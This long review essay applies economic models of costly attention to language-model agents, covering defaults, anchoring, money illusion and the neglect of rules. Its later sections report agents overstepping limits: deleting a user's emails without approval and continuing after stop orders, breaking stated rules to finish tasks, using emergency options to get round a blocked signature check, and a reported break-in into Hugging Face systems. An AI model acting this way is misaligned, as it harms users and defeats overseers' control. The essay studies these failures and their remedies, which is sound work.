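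A model trained when to stop may have learned a rule that suits only the prices it saw in training, so it is important to know whether it adjusts to new ones. The results in *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) are somewhat encouraging. It trained a model to divide 1,024 tokens among three problems, and the model still beat a version without the full training when given four or five problems, or 1,536 tokens. But the larger budget changed the model's capacity rather than the price of processing, so that test doesn't show whether the model adjusts to new prices.

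Ding and colleagues gave an agent a data file to read without telling it the format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or write code based on a guess and see whether it ran. Each test and each run of the code reduced the reward by an amount stated in the prompt, and the relative size of these reductions varied from case to case. When running code reduces the reward only slightly, guessing first can be the better plan.

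Reinforcement learning on this discounted reward raised it from 0.229 to 0.259, partly by cutting the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13. But the trained agent never ran code before testing, whatever the relative penalties for the two actions. It learned to gather less information overall without learning to change its first action when the penalties changed, even though it received both the penalties and the reward throughout training.

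Ding and colleagues then added a small predictor that estimated the likely format from the file's name, and put its probabilities in the prompt. The agent now guessed first in some cases, and tested first more often as the penalty for running code rose relative to the penalty for testing, as prediction 2 requires. It did this even without further training, and training with the probabilities raised the reward to 0.268. The agent without the predictor had been trained on examples with the same connection between names and formats, but hadn't turned it into probabilities it could weigh against the penalties.

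## Do language models show the defaults, anchoring and inattention found in people?

People often accept whatever option is already selected, and shopping agents built on language models do so even more readily. Researchers at Paderborn University report this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. In a simulated online grocery shop, they had 3,600 agents each choose between two products in six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set high.

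In one version of the shop, one product in each category was preselected. In another, one product carried a label for highest customer satisfaction. The researchers balanced which product was preselected or labeled, so the agents would have chosen it half the time if the preselection or label had no effect.

| Version of the shop | Chose the target product, reasoning off | Chose the target product, high reasoning |
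|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Target preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Target labelled as most satisfying | 96% | 98% |

These averages combine models that behaved very differently. High reasoning reduced how often Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is about chance, but raised how often GPT-5.4-mini chose the labelled product from 91% to 99%. Preselection multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 16 in the three smaller models and by 5 in the three larger ones. The label affected the larger models more, multiplying the odds by about 108, compared with about 18 in the smaller ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison by size and treat it as tentative.

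### When keeping the default makes sense

Suppose the alternative to a default is equally likely to be better or worse by an amount g, and finding out which costs c. Checking gains the decision-maker g half the time, or g/2 on average, so they should keep the default without checking whenever g is below 2c.

In the Paderborn shop, the user was planning a meal for friends and stated no preference between the products, so g was close to zero. Even a tiny cost would justify keeping every default. But an agent with no information cost would also have had little reason to change one. The 92% therefore doesn't show that looking was costly, and both descriptions were on the page anyway. (In the paid-information game, by contrast, accepting a default saved points.)

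The drop to 86% would fit economic models of costly information if switching reasoning on makes comparison easier. But the setting also changes how the language model arrives at any answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of easier comparison.

The satisfaction label is a different kind of influence because it contains information. When two products look alike, it is sensible to choose the one customers like better. The rise from 96% to 98% may therefore mean only that reasoning made the agents use this information more consistently.

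### What a label is worth

When nearly every agent chooses the labelled product, the share choosing it can't show how strong the label is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) therefore measured the strength of labels in money. They showed models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a one-sentence label to one of them, such as a claim that only a few were left. They then raised that product's price in steps of up to 26% to find the price at which the models chose it only half the time.

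The experiment ran 113,472 trials with seven models, including GPT-4o and several others that are now old. In six conditions, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. Yet the price premium that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% across these conditions. On a $100 pair of headphones, that is $1.60 for the weakest sentence and $21.40 for the strongest.

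A label's influence declines as following it becomes more expensive, which models of costly attention predict. But any buyer who sees some value in a label and weighs it against the price would behave the same way. The agent could already see both prices, so it had nothing further to find out.

Buecheler and colleagues found one of their largest premiums for a difference in wording, which is harder to defend as good use of information. A product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" sounds better than one that 1 in 10 buyers return, although the facts are identical. Under the Shannon cost, a decision-maker has no reason to pay more because a seller phrases the same fact differently.

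The models also tended to choose whichever product came first, a bias that an average can hide. If an agent always picks the first product, and the labelled one comes first in half the trials, the agent will choose the labelled product half the time and appear indifferent to labels. A person who stops at the first of 50 search results saves effort, but a model given two short descriptions in one prompt processes both, whichever it chooses.

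*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between pairs of products, with more than 80,000 trials for the models. Ratings, prices and persuasive messages all affected the models far more than the people. A decision-maker in Gabaix's model responds too weakly to the facts, so this doesn't look like inattention.

In the same experiments, price mattered somewhat less when the products also differed in rating. The study interprets this as a hierarchy of rules in which ratings come first. In Gabaix's model, by contrast, attention to price wouldn't depend on the ratings. A simpler possibility is that the rating alone already determines most choices, so price can change few of them.

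### Fees in the small print

In the sparse max, a shopper ignores a small tax or fee because it hardly affects what they should buy. Inattention similarly explains left-digit bias, the tendency to see $4.99 as much cheaper than $5.00. Someone who gives the cents half their proper weight perceives $4.99 as about $4.50, so a difference of one cent feels like about 50 cents. *Left-Digit Bias* (2026) combines the two topics in an experiment on how people respond to a tax. Nobody appears to have run a sales-tax or left-digit experiment on language models.

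*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) provides the closest test, using a simulated market for rental cars. A rental cost about $70 a day, plus a fee of up to $12 for an add-on that the seller had selected in advance. The renter, played by the open model Qwen3.8-27B, could cancel the add-on online before a deadline stated deep in a 20-clause agreement. The model's instructions mentioned neither the fee nor the deadline.

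The simulated renter read the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas a study that tracked real shoppers found that between 0.1% and 1% opened a licence agreement. The renter's workload hardly affected whether it read them, although a busy day should leave less time for reading. This goes against prediction 2, that agents acquire less information when it is harder to acquire.

But reading often didn't prevent the fee. The renter cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals, and on 25% when the fee was small. Costly attention also predicts fewer cancellations when the fee is small, but the difference here was in acting on the information, not in acquiring it. When a second copy of the model acted as an assistant that summarised the terms and set reminders, the renter cancelled in time on 93% of rentals. This rose to 97% when the assistant could also cancel the add-on itself.

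Huang and Xiao conclude that the model's weakness is follow-through. Their finding that the renter, without an assistant, failed to secure any car on about one day in six supports this, since nobody had hidden the need for one. But the renter's notepad was limited in length, so it may have read the deadline and then lost track of it. Changing the notepad's length would help separate these explanations. The rates come from samples of only 30 to 40 simulated days and describe one model.

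Agents with suitable instructions may also handle hidden fees better than people do. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), field experiments show that people buy more, and choose more expensive versions, when sellers reveal fees late. A user can give an agent a strict budget and tell it to stop whenever it can't determine the total price.

### Anchors as starting beliefs

An anchor is an irrelevant number that influences a later estimate. In the costly-information explanation, people start from the anchor and adjust towards the evidence until further adjustment isn't worth the effort. In Gabaix's formula, the anchor takes the place of the default. With an anchor of 80, evidence that points to 40 and attention of 0.75, the estimate is 50.

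*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models for anchoring and five other biases. It used 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, each with a neutral version and a version designed to produce a bias, and collected 12,350 answers. The bias score is the average shift in answers from the neutral version to the biasing one, as a share of the answer scale. It is positive when the answers shift in the direction people's usually do.

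| Bias | Average score | Reliable across scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |

Anchors moved answers by about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, and every model showed the effect. Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, known as framing, moved answers by more than three points, but in the opposite direction from people's. Each bias was tested with five scenarios, so the evidence on the other biases is weak.

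More reasoning didn't reduce anchoring. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many each model used. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from none to an average of 620, and DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,600 at its highest settings, but none of the six biases changed reliably with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens under every positive limit, so its results can show only whether reasoning differs from no reasoning, not whether more reasoning helps.

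If the models anchored because adjusting took effort, extra reasoning should have brought their answers closer to the neutral ones. Asking them to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered the score in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average. That drop is about a tenth of the anchoring effect and could be due to chance.

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that reasoning did help in simulated price negotiations where the seller used an anchor. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ lost less as buyers when they were warned about the tactic, and QwQ lost less even without a warning. This would fit costly attention, because a buyer has a payoff at stake, while a reader of a management scenario gains nothing from a better answer. However, the experiments also used different models and tasks.

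*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when their own answers were accurate, while confident models did not, even when their answers were wrong. As in Gabaix's noise example, this could happen without any information cost. Suppose a model's own estimate is 40 and it treats an anchor of 80 as a measurement with a standard deviation of 20. The best combination of the two is 48 if the model's own estimate has a standard deviation of 10, and about 68 if that standard deviation is 30.

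The mistake is then treating an irrelevant number as evidence at all. Models could easily learn to do this from ordinary text, where the numbers in a question usually are relevant to the answer.

### Money illusion and inflation

Money illusion means judging sums of money without allowing for inflation. The costly-information explanation is that the dollar amount is on the page, while the inflation-adjusted one takes a calculation. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from a well-known 1997 study by Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky. Each of the 12 scenarios produced 60 answers.

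| Answer | Models | People in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% raise without inflation beats a 5% raise with 4% inflation in economic terms | 98% | 71% |
| The best house sale is the one with the highest inflation-adjusted return | 98% | 37% |
| Drinking a $20 wine that now sells for $75 costs $75 | 97% | 20% |
| The bookseller with the larger dollar profit made the better deal | 77% | 87% |

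The models avoided money illusion on the first three questions but mostly showed it on the bookseller question, by the researchers' interpretation. They also answered more like people when asked which of the two workers with raises was happier, with 53% choosing the one with the larger nominal raise, compared with 64% of people. But that question is about someone else's feelings, so a model could choose that worker by predicting money illusion in people, without being subject to it.

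A question about contracts provides a better test. It offered a choice between selling computers in two years at a fixed price and selling them at the market price at that time, which protects against inflation. When the wording spelled out the effect of inflation on real profit, the models always chose the market price, compared with 81% of people. When the wording emphasised dollar amounts, the models chose it 60% of the time and people 59%. With neutral wording, the figures were 72% for the models and 54% for people.

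We would expect this result if working out the real value took effort and some wordings made that effort unnecessary. Sensitivity to wording alone would produce the same result. A test with a larger contract could distinguish the two explanations. If the calculation was skipped because it wasn't worth the effort, the difference between wordings should shrink when more money is at stake.

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) of the Bank of England found a pattern that costly attention can't easily explain. They asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to answer the Bank's household survey as people of various ages, incomes and regions. The prompt gave separate inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. They varied these rates and measured how much the model's estimate of overall inflation changed.

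| Prices | Share of household spending | Change in the estimate per extra point of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 0.77, but almost none between 0% and 2% |

The model gave food four times its proper weight. People also overweight food, but by less. In the Bank's survey data, an extra point of food inflation goes with a rise of about 0.3 points in perceived overall inflation. If all prices rose one point faster, the model's estimate would rise by 1.6 points over the ranges where it responds steadily. Inattention could make the estimate rise by less than one point, but it wouldn't produce this overreaction when the prompt states every rate.

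The flat response between 0% and 2% looks more like inattention, since a small number had no effect on the model's response. But the "everything else" category accounts for 79% of spending, so the sparse max would be unlikely to drop it before food or energy.

Imitating people explains the models' extra weight on food, but it does not explain all of their answers. Among real respondents, those aged 55 to 64 estimated inflation about 5 points higher than those aged 16 to 24, after adjusting for other characteristics. Among simulated respondents, the older group's estimate was slightly lower than the younger group's. For estimates of current inflation, the correlation between real people's answers and those of the models simulating them was at most 0.05.

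### Do models retrieve textbook answers?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models should not deviate from the textbook solutions to well-known strategic games in the way people do. He writes a person's decision as the textbook solution plus a correction, δ, which arises because people can't carry out the full calculation. The solutions to famous games are in a model's training data, so the model can retrieve them without doing the calculation. In unfamiliar games the model must calculate, and its errors should differ from people's.

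The money-illusion results partly support this. The models gave the economist's answer to three famous questions almost every time, and some of their answers named the 1997 study. Teo also cites work in which models played closer to the theoretical solution than people did in a number-guessing game, and came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game as their reasoning ability improved.

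His own survey of experiments, however, contains a serious counterexample. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the textbook solution is never to cooperate, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In the dictator game, where one player decides how to split a sum and the textbook solution is to keep everything, GPT-3.5 also gave away more than people did. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and models that reason better may behave differently, but retrieval alone doesn't explain these results.

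However, training data contains what people do as well as what theory recommends. When a prompt makes a model act as if it were averse to losses, Teo's explanation is that the model retrieves examples of such behaviour from this data. But if a model can retrieve either kind of answer, the argument is incomplete without a reason why it would retrieve the theoretical one when nobody asks for it.

Anchoring raises a similar problem for Teo's prediction. Psychology textbooks explain the bias and advise readers to ignore irrelevant numbers, yet all seven models Kraishan tested shifted their answers toward such numbers. Teo's prediction is about strategic games with known solutions, and Kraishan's scenarios were neither games nor famous, so the result doesn't directly refute it. The result does show that a model can still have a bias after learning about it.

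### Costly attention, imitation or wording

Costly attention is one of three plausible explanations for these results. A model may also have learned human habits from text, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty can help preserve them. Or it may react to details of wording that have no connection with costs or human psychology. Many published experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they only test whether a bias is present. The table shows what each explanation predicts when an experimenter changes the conditions.

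| Change | Costly attention | Imitation of human text | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes | Bias shrinks | Bias changes as people's would | No consistent change |
| Make checking free | Bias disappears | Bias can remain | Bias can remain |
| Use an unfamiliar version of a famous experiment | Bias stays the same | Bias weakens if the model had copied that experiment | Bias changes unpredictably |
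| Rephrase the same facts | Little change | Little change | Large change |

Raising the stakes can't by itself show whether a model's biases come from costly attention or from imitating people, because people's biases also tend to shrink when more is at stake. A better test is to make the information freely available and see whether the biases remain. The grocery agents had both descriptions in front of them, and Kraishan's models had every relevant fact in the prompt, so the effort of acquiring information can't explain either result. Using the facts could still take effort, but then more reasoning should have reduced anchoring.

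There is less evidence from unfamiliar versions of the experiments. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six open models with new questions and anchors, to reduce the chance that the models were recalling the originals. Most of the effects were in the same direction as in people, but their size varied a good deal between models. So the models weren't just repeating a famous experiment, though they may have learned a more general tendency to move their answers towards numbers in the question.

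The reversed framing effect is evidence against simple imitation, because a model that copied people would err in the same direction as they do. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational answers may have made them overcorrect. He also notes that someone who cared only about average payoffs would produce the reversed loss-aversion scores. If so, the two versions of those scenarios aren't equivalent, and a negative score isn't necessarily an error.

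A version of the grocery shop with real trade-offs could test costly attention more directly. The agent would see a preselected product and could pay a fee, c, to learn whether the alternative was better or worse by a stated amount, g. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the agent should pay to check only when g is more than 2c. That threshold is 20 cents for a 10-cent fee and 40 cents for a 20-cent fee. If the agent instead keeps defaults out of habit or because of the page's wording, there is no reason to expect its threshold to double when the fee does.

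## Do agents neglect inconspicuous constraints and safety details as these models predict?

An agent that sorts a user's email may work for hours before it reaches a message covered by the rule "ask before deleting". Models of costly information predict that an agent will ignore such a rule entirely if the rule rarely applies or if the agent loses little by breaking it. In the hazard problem, if one case in ten is hazardous, the decision-maker starts checking only when the loss L exceeds about 1.90.

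The sparse max has a similar cut-off. Suppose a variable equals 1 when a rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. If the rule applies in a share q of cases, and s measures how much a mistake about it matters to the agent, the variable's importance Λ is s·q(1 − q). With s = 10 and a price of attention of 0.5, a rule that applies in 10% of cases gets attention of 0.44, and one that applies in 5% gets none.

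L and s measure the agent's own loss, and for a trained model the nearest equivalent is the reward it lost for a breach in training. Suppose a wrongly deleted inbox is a loss of 1,000 to the user, but a breach subtracted only 1.5 from the agent's reward. If the rule applies in one case in ten, the model predicts that the agent will never check it. If training rewarded finishing the task and did not penalise breaches, information about the rule would be worth nothing to the agent.

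Layout doesn't matter under the Shannon cost (prediction 5), so that cost can't explain why an agent would neglect small print in particular. A model can predict this only if the price of attention varies from rule to rule. In the sparse max example, doubling the price to 1 for the rule that applies in 10% of cases would reduce attention to it from 0.44 to zero. As with shortcut learning, though, researchers would have to measure these prices independently of the neglect they are meant to explain.

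### Four explanations for a broken rule

An agent can break a rule for reasons that have nothing to do with inattention. The agent's records can help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What the records would contain | Resembles inattention? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule had left the context | No trace of the rule in the text the model received | Yes |
| The rule was present but unused | The rule in the text, but behaviour the same as without it | Yes |
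| The agent noticed and overrode it | Reasoning that mentions the rule, followed by a breach | No |
| The agent misread it | Reasoning that applies the rule wrongly, for example by treating a reminder as permission | No |

Even when a rule has dropped out of an agent's context, the loss fits models of costly information only if some process weighed the rule's value against the space it took up. An agent's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how it reached its decision.

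### More rules at once

The simplest tests increase the number of instructions a model must follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to include particular keywords in a text and raised the number of these instructions from 10 to 500. The strongest models' performance was stable up to a certain number of instructions and then fell more sharply.

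In Gabaix's model, adding rules shouldn't have this effect, because the decision-maker weighs the benefit of attending to each rule against the same penalty for attention, however many other rules there are. Sims's model caps total capacity, so rules compete for it. A level that holds steady and then falls as rules are added fits a cap better than a fixed penalty.

Conflict between instructions could also cause a decline. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested up to ten instructions and found that tension between them was an important factor. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) rules out conflict by using only instructions that a model can satisfy together, up to ten for writing and six for code. It still treats declining performance as the pattern to model.

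Tests closer to office work use long policy documents. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed very long instructions perfectly. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) placed agents in 65 simulated companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best system passed 36.2% of trials, and most leading models passed fewer than 25%. Typical failures included skipping checks, losing details during the task, and letting a recent request override the policy.

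Such scores can make neglect look more common than it is, because one failed criterion fails the whole trial. *HANDBOOK.md* has 824 criteria, or about 13 per company. If each trial covers one company and failures are independent, a pass rate of 36.2% means the agent meets each criterion about 92% of the time.

None of these results shows that models drop the least important rules first. The keyword rules, for example, all applied every time and mattered equally.

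### Rules from the start of a long run

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether agents keep following rules they read early on. Twelve models investigated a simulated server failure. In the second turn, each model read a file with three formatting requirements and five prohibitions. Gamage then asked it for a long report at some point between turns 5 and 25. The table gives results for Mistral Large 3, Gamage's main example.

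| Rule | Followed at turn 5 | Followed at turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 100% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 97% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 87% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 53% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 20% |

Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions decays while compliance with requirements persists. The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests, because most of the decay is in compliance with the rule against bullet points. In the other three models with results for each rule, compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 90% or more throughout. Qwen 3.5 also broke the requirement to end every response with a fixed tag more than half the time at every turn tested. Gemma 4 followed every rule in the runs without added material.

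The pattern also goes against the prediction about rules that rarely apply. Models broke the rule against bullet points most often, even though they usually write incident reports with bullet points and the rule would have changed almost every report. A model seldom needs the word "however", so it could appear to follow the rule against that word while ignoring it. Errors did lean towards a default (prediction 4), but the default was the model's usual way of writing.

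Imitation could account for some of the difference between requirements and prohibitions. Every report number that a model writes becomes an example for its next response, but a response that avoids bullet points gives it nothing to copy. If the model does use bullet points once, they become an example too. Gamage thinks diluted attention weights matter more, but acknowledges that the experiment can't isolate the effect of imitation.

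### Rules lost in summaries

When an agent's context window is nearly full, its software often replaces the history with a short summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, blamed compaction after an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of her emails. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked the agent to suggest what to delete but do nothing until she approved. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

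If so, the rule had left the context. This is Yue's explanation, not an analysis by OpenClaw's developers. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The reply seems to contradict her explanation, but it is poor evidence that the agent had noticed and overridden the rule while deleting emails, because her question had just restated the rule.

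Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words. The model may not have received these messages while a batch of deletions was running, or it may have received them and continued. Yue also said that she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she removed such lines from the agent's files, so its instructions may have conflicted.

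Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction. After compaction, when a message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did this in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%). Most of the violations therefore fit the explanation that the rule had left the context.

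*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models from different companies. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule still in the full history | 0% |
| History replaced by a summary | 30% |
| No rule ever stated | 47% |

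In a subset of the runs, including some in which Chen tried to make the summary omit the rule, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary but broke 38% of those that were missing. An agent that has lost a rule thus behaves much like one that never had it. The summary is the main cause of the violations, rather than the agent that reads it. When Chen gave three different agents summaries written by GLM-5.1, they broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs. GLM-5.1 itself broke it in 53% of runs when given a summary by DeepSeek-V4.

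Compaction looks like the economists' problem because space in the summary is limited, and each sentence about a rule leaves less room for something else. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. This matches prediction 2, that agents use less information when its price rises, although a cap on the amount of information would have the same effect without any change in price.

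The explanation that the rules weren't worth the space is less plausible, because a rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a typical history at the point of compaction. Chen argues that developers design summaries to keep the task going, so standing rules look like old material. In the hazard problem, L would then be close to zero for whatever writes the summary.

But a low value on rules can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of users' rules on average. Asking specifically for the rules raised their value, but summaries of long chats still kept less than 40% of them. In the same chats, a small model that read the user's messages one at a time and listed any rules it found kept 90%. This suggests that a model often fails to find the rules in a long history. In one set of agent histories, summaries kept about 90% of the rules when the history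 was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, deliberately removed rules from agents' summaries. In 1,800 runs with five models, agents rarely took a forbidden action while the rules were visible, even under a tight deadline, so pressure to finish was not enough to cause violations. When the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 55% of runs in the main study, although a permitted way to do the job remained open throughout. Because the rules were removed on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often summaries omit them without intervention.

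### Rules noticed and broken

Keeping the rule in view improves compliance much less when obeying it means leaving the task unfinished. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models 97 office tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a rule. In one task, an agent had to pay out a research grant, but the procedure required two signatures and the payment had only one. Nobody was available to give the second, so the agent could only stop and report the problem or break the rule.

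Lee and colleagues varied where the rule appeared and whether they pressured the agent to finish. In the persistent condition, the instructions told the agent not to stop until the job was done, and automated messages prompted it to resume work up to six times.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
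| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents do not seem to have overlooked the rules in documents, even though these rules resemble small print. When persistent agents broke one, it had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. A language model also judged a sample of runs in which only persistence had led to a violation. In 89% of the document cases, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The reason agents stated most often was the user's goal. They rarely misread an automated reminder as the user's permission, doing so in only 4 of 91 violations.

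A rationally inattentive decision-maker wouldn't spend effort learning a rule and then ignore it. But the agent had to read the document to do the job, so learning the rule took almost no extra effort. The simplest explanation is that these agents put more weight on finishing the job than on following a document's rule. Their training may have attached a higher loss to disobeying the user. A low L can therefore lead an agent to neglect a rule that takes effort to find, and to deliberately break one that is in plain view.

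The models also varied widely around these averages. With persistence and the rule in a document, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. Lee and colleagues didn't test any proprietary models.

They compare their impossible tasks with those that contributed to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cite OpenAI's technical report, published in August, which found that agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks. When the agents couldn't solve a task, they increasingly turned to methods that were out of bounds.

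This sequence suggests that the agents overrode the boundary. If they had lost it or never used it, we would have less reason to expect forbidden methods to become more common as permitted ones failed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same sequence could occur if the agents just tried easier methods first or misread where the boundary lay.

Other benchmarks also look for deliberate breaches. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents performance targets that conflict with rules they understand. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) compares agents under low and high pressure, and grades their reasoning on a scale from justified refusal to explicitly overriding the rule, a distinction that a count of violations would miss.

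### Measured effects of the remedies

Models of costly information suggest making a rule cheaper to notice or making its breach more expensive. The largest measured improvements come from keeping the rule in the context:

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the rule once after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% |
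| Copy the rule word for word into the context after every summary (Chen) | Runs that broke the rule | 30% | 0% |
| List the user's rules separately and add them to the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Correct choices between two responses | About 54% | 93% to 96% |
| Call the rule an important constraint (Wang and colleagues, one model with two summary prompts) | Summaries that kept the rule | 9% and 24% | 22% and 38% |

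**Repeating rules.** Chen's method prevented every violation even when the relevant rule was one of 16 in the protected list. It also didn't make agents refuse too much, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original history. Restating a rule was less effective in the inbox experiment, where 13 of 100 sessions still led to deletions. The rule was in the latest message, so it can't have left the context, but the agent may have read the accompanying request to continue as the approval it was waiting for.

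Detecting constraints automatically helps less reliably. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) examined 622 constraints from 50 agent configurations. In three settings, a standard compression tool kept 55%, 18% and 2% of them. Finding constraints by their wording and putting them back raised these figures to 83%, 65% and 60%.

**Placing rules near the action.** Summaries generally kept rules more often when the user had stated them late in the conversation, close to the request for a summary, though this didn't hold in one set of agent histories. In Lee and colleagues' tasks, many agents went ahead with a payment even though the payment tool had just shown them that the signature was missing. Putting the signature rule in the user's instruction worked far better, which suggests that these agents gave the user's words more authority.

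None of these experiments varied the penalty for breaking a rule during training, so they don't test the advice to raise it. The hazard problem predicts that a larger penalty would have no effect until it passed the threshold. Chen's results hint that training can protect a rule. After compaction, violations of companies' own rules rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, rose by only 6. Models often refuse requests to break these norms without being told to, so losing the written rule matters less. The comparison doesn't show how large a penalty training would need.

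Elder and colleagues forced a check by adding a step that works on a response after the model has written it. With this step, the share of instructions the model followed rose by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten.

A compulsory check can also block an action, but many tools in *Unfinished-Bench* had an emergency option. The most common violation, accounting for 52 of the 178 examined, was using this option after the normal route had failed. In one run, the software blocked an agent from signing under an authorised person's name, and the agent released the orders through the emergency option instead.
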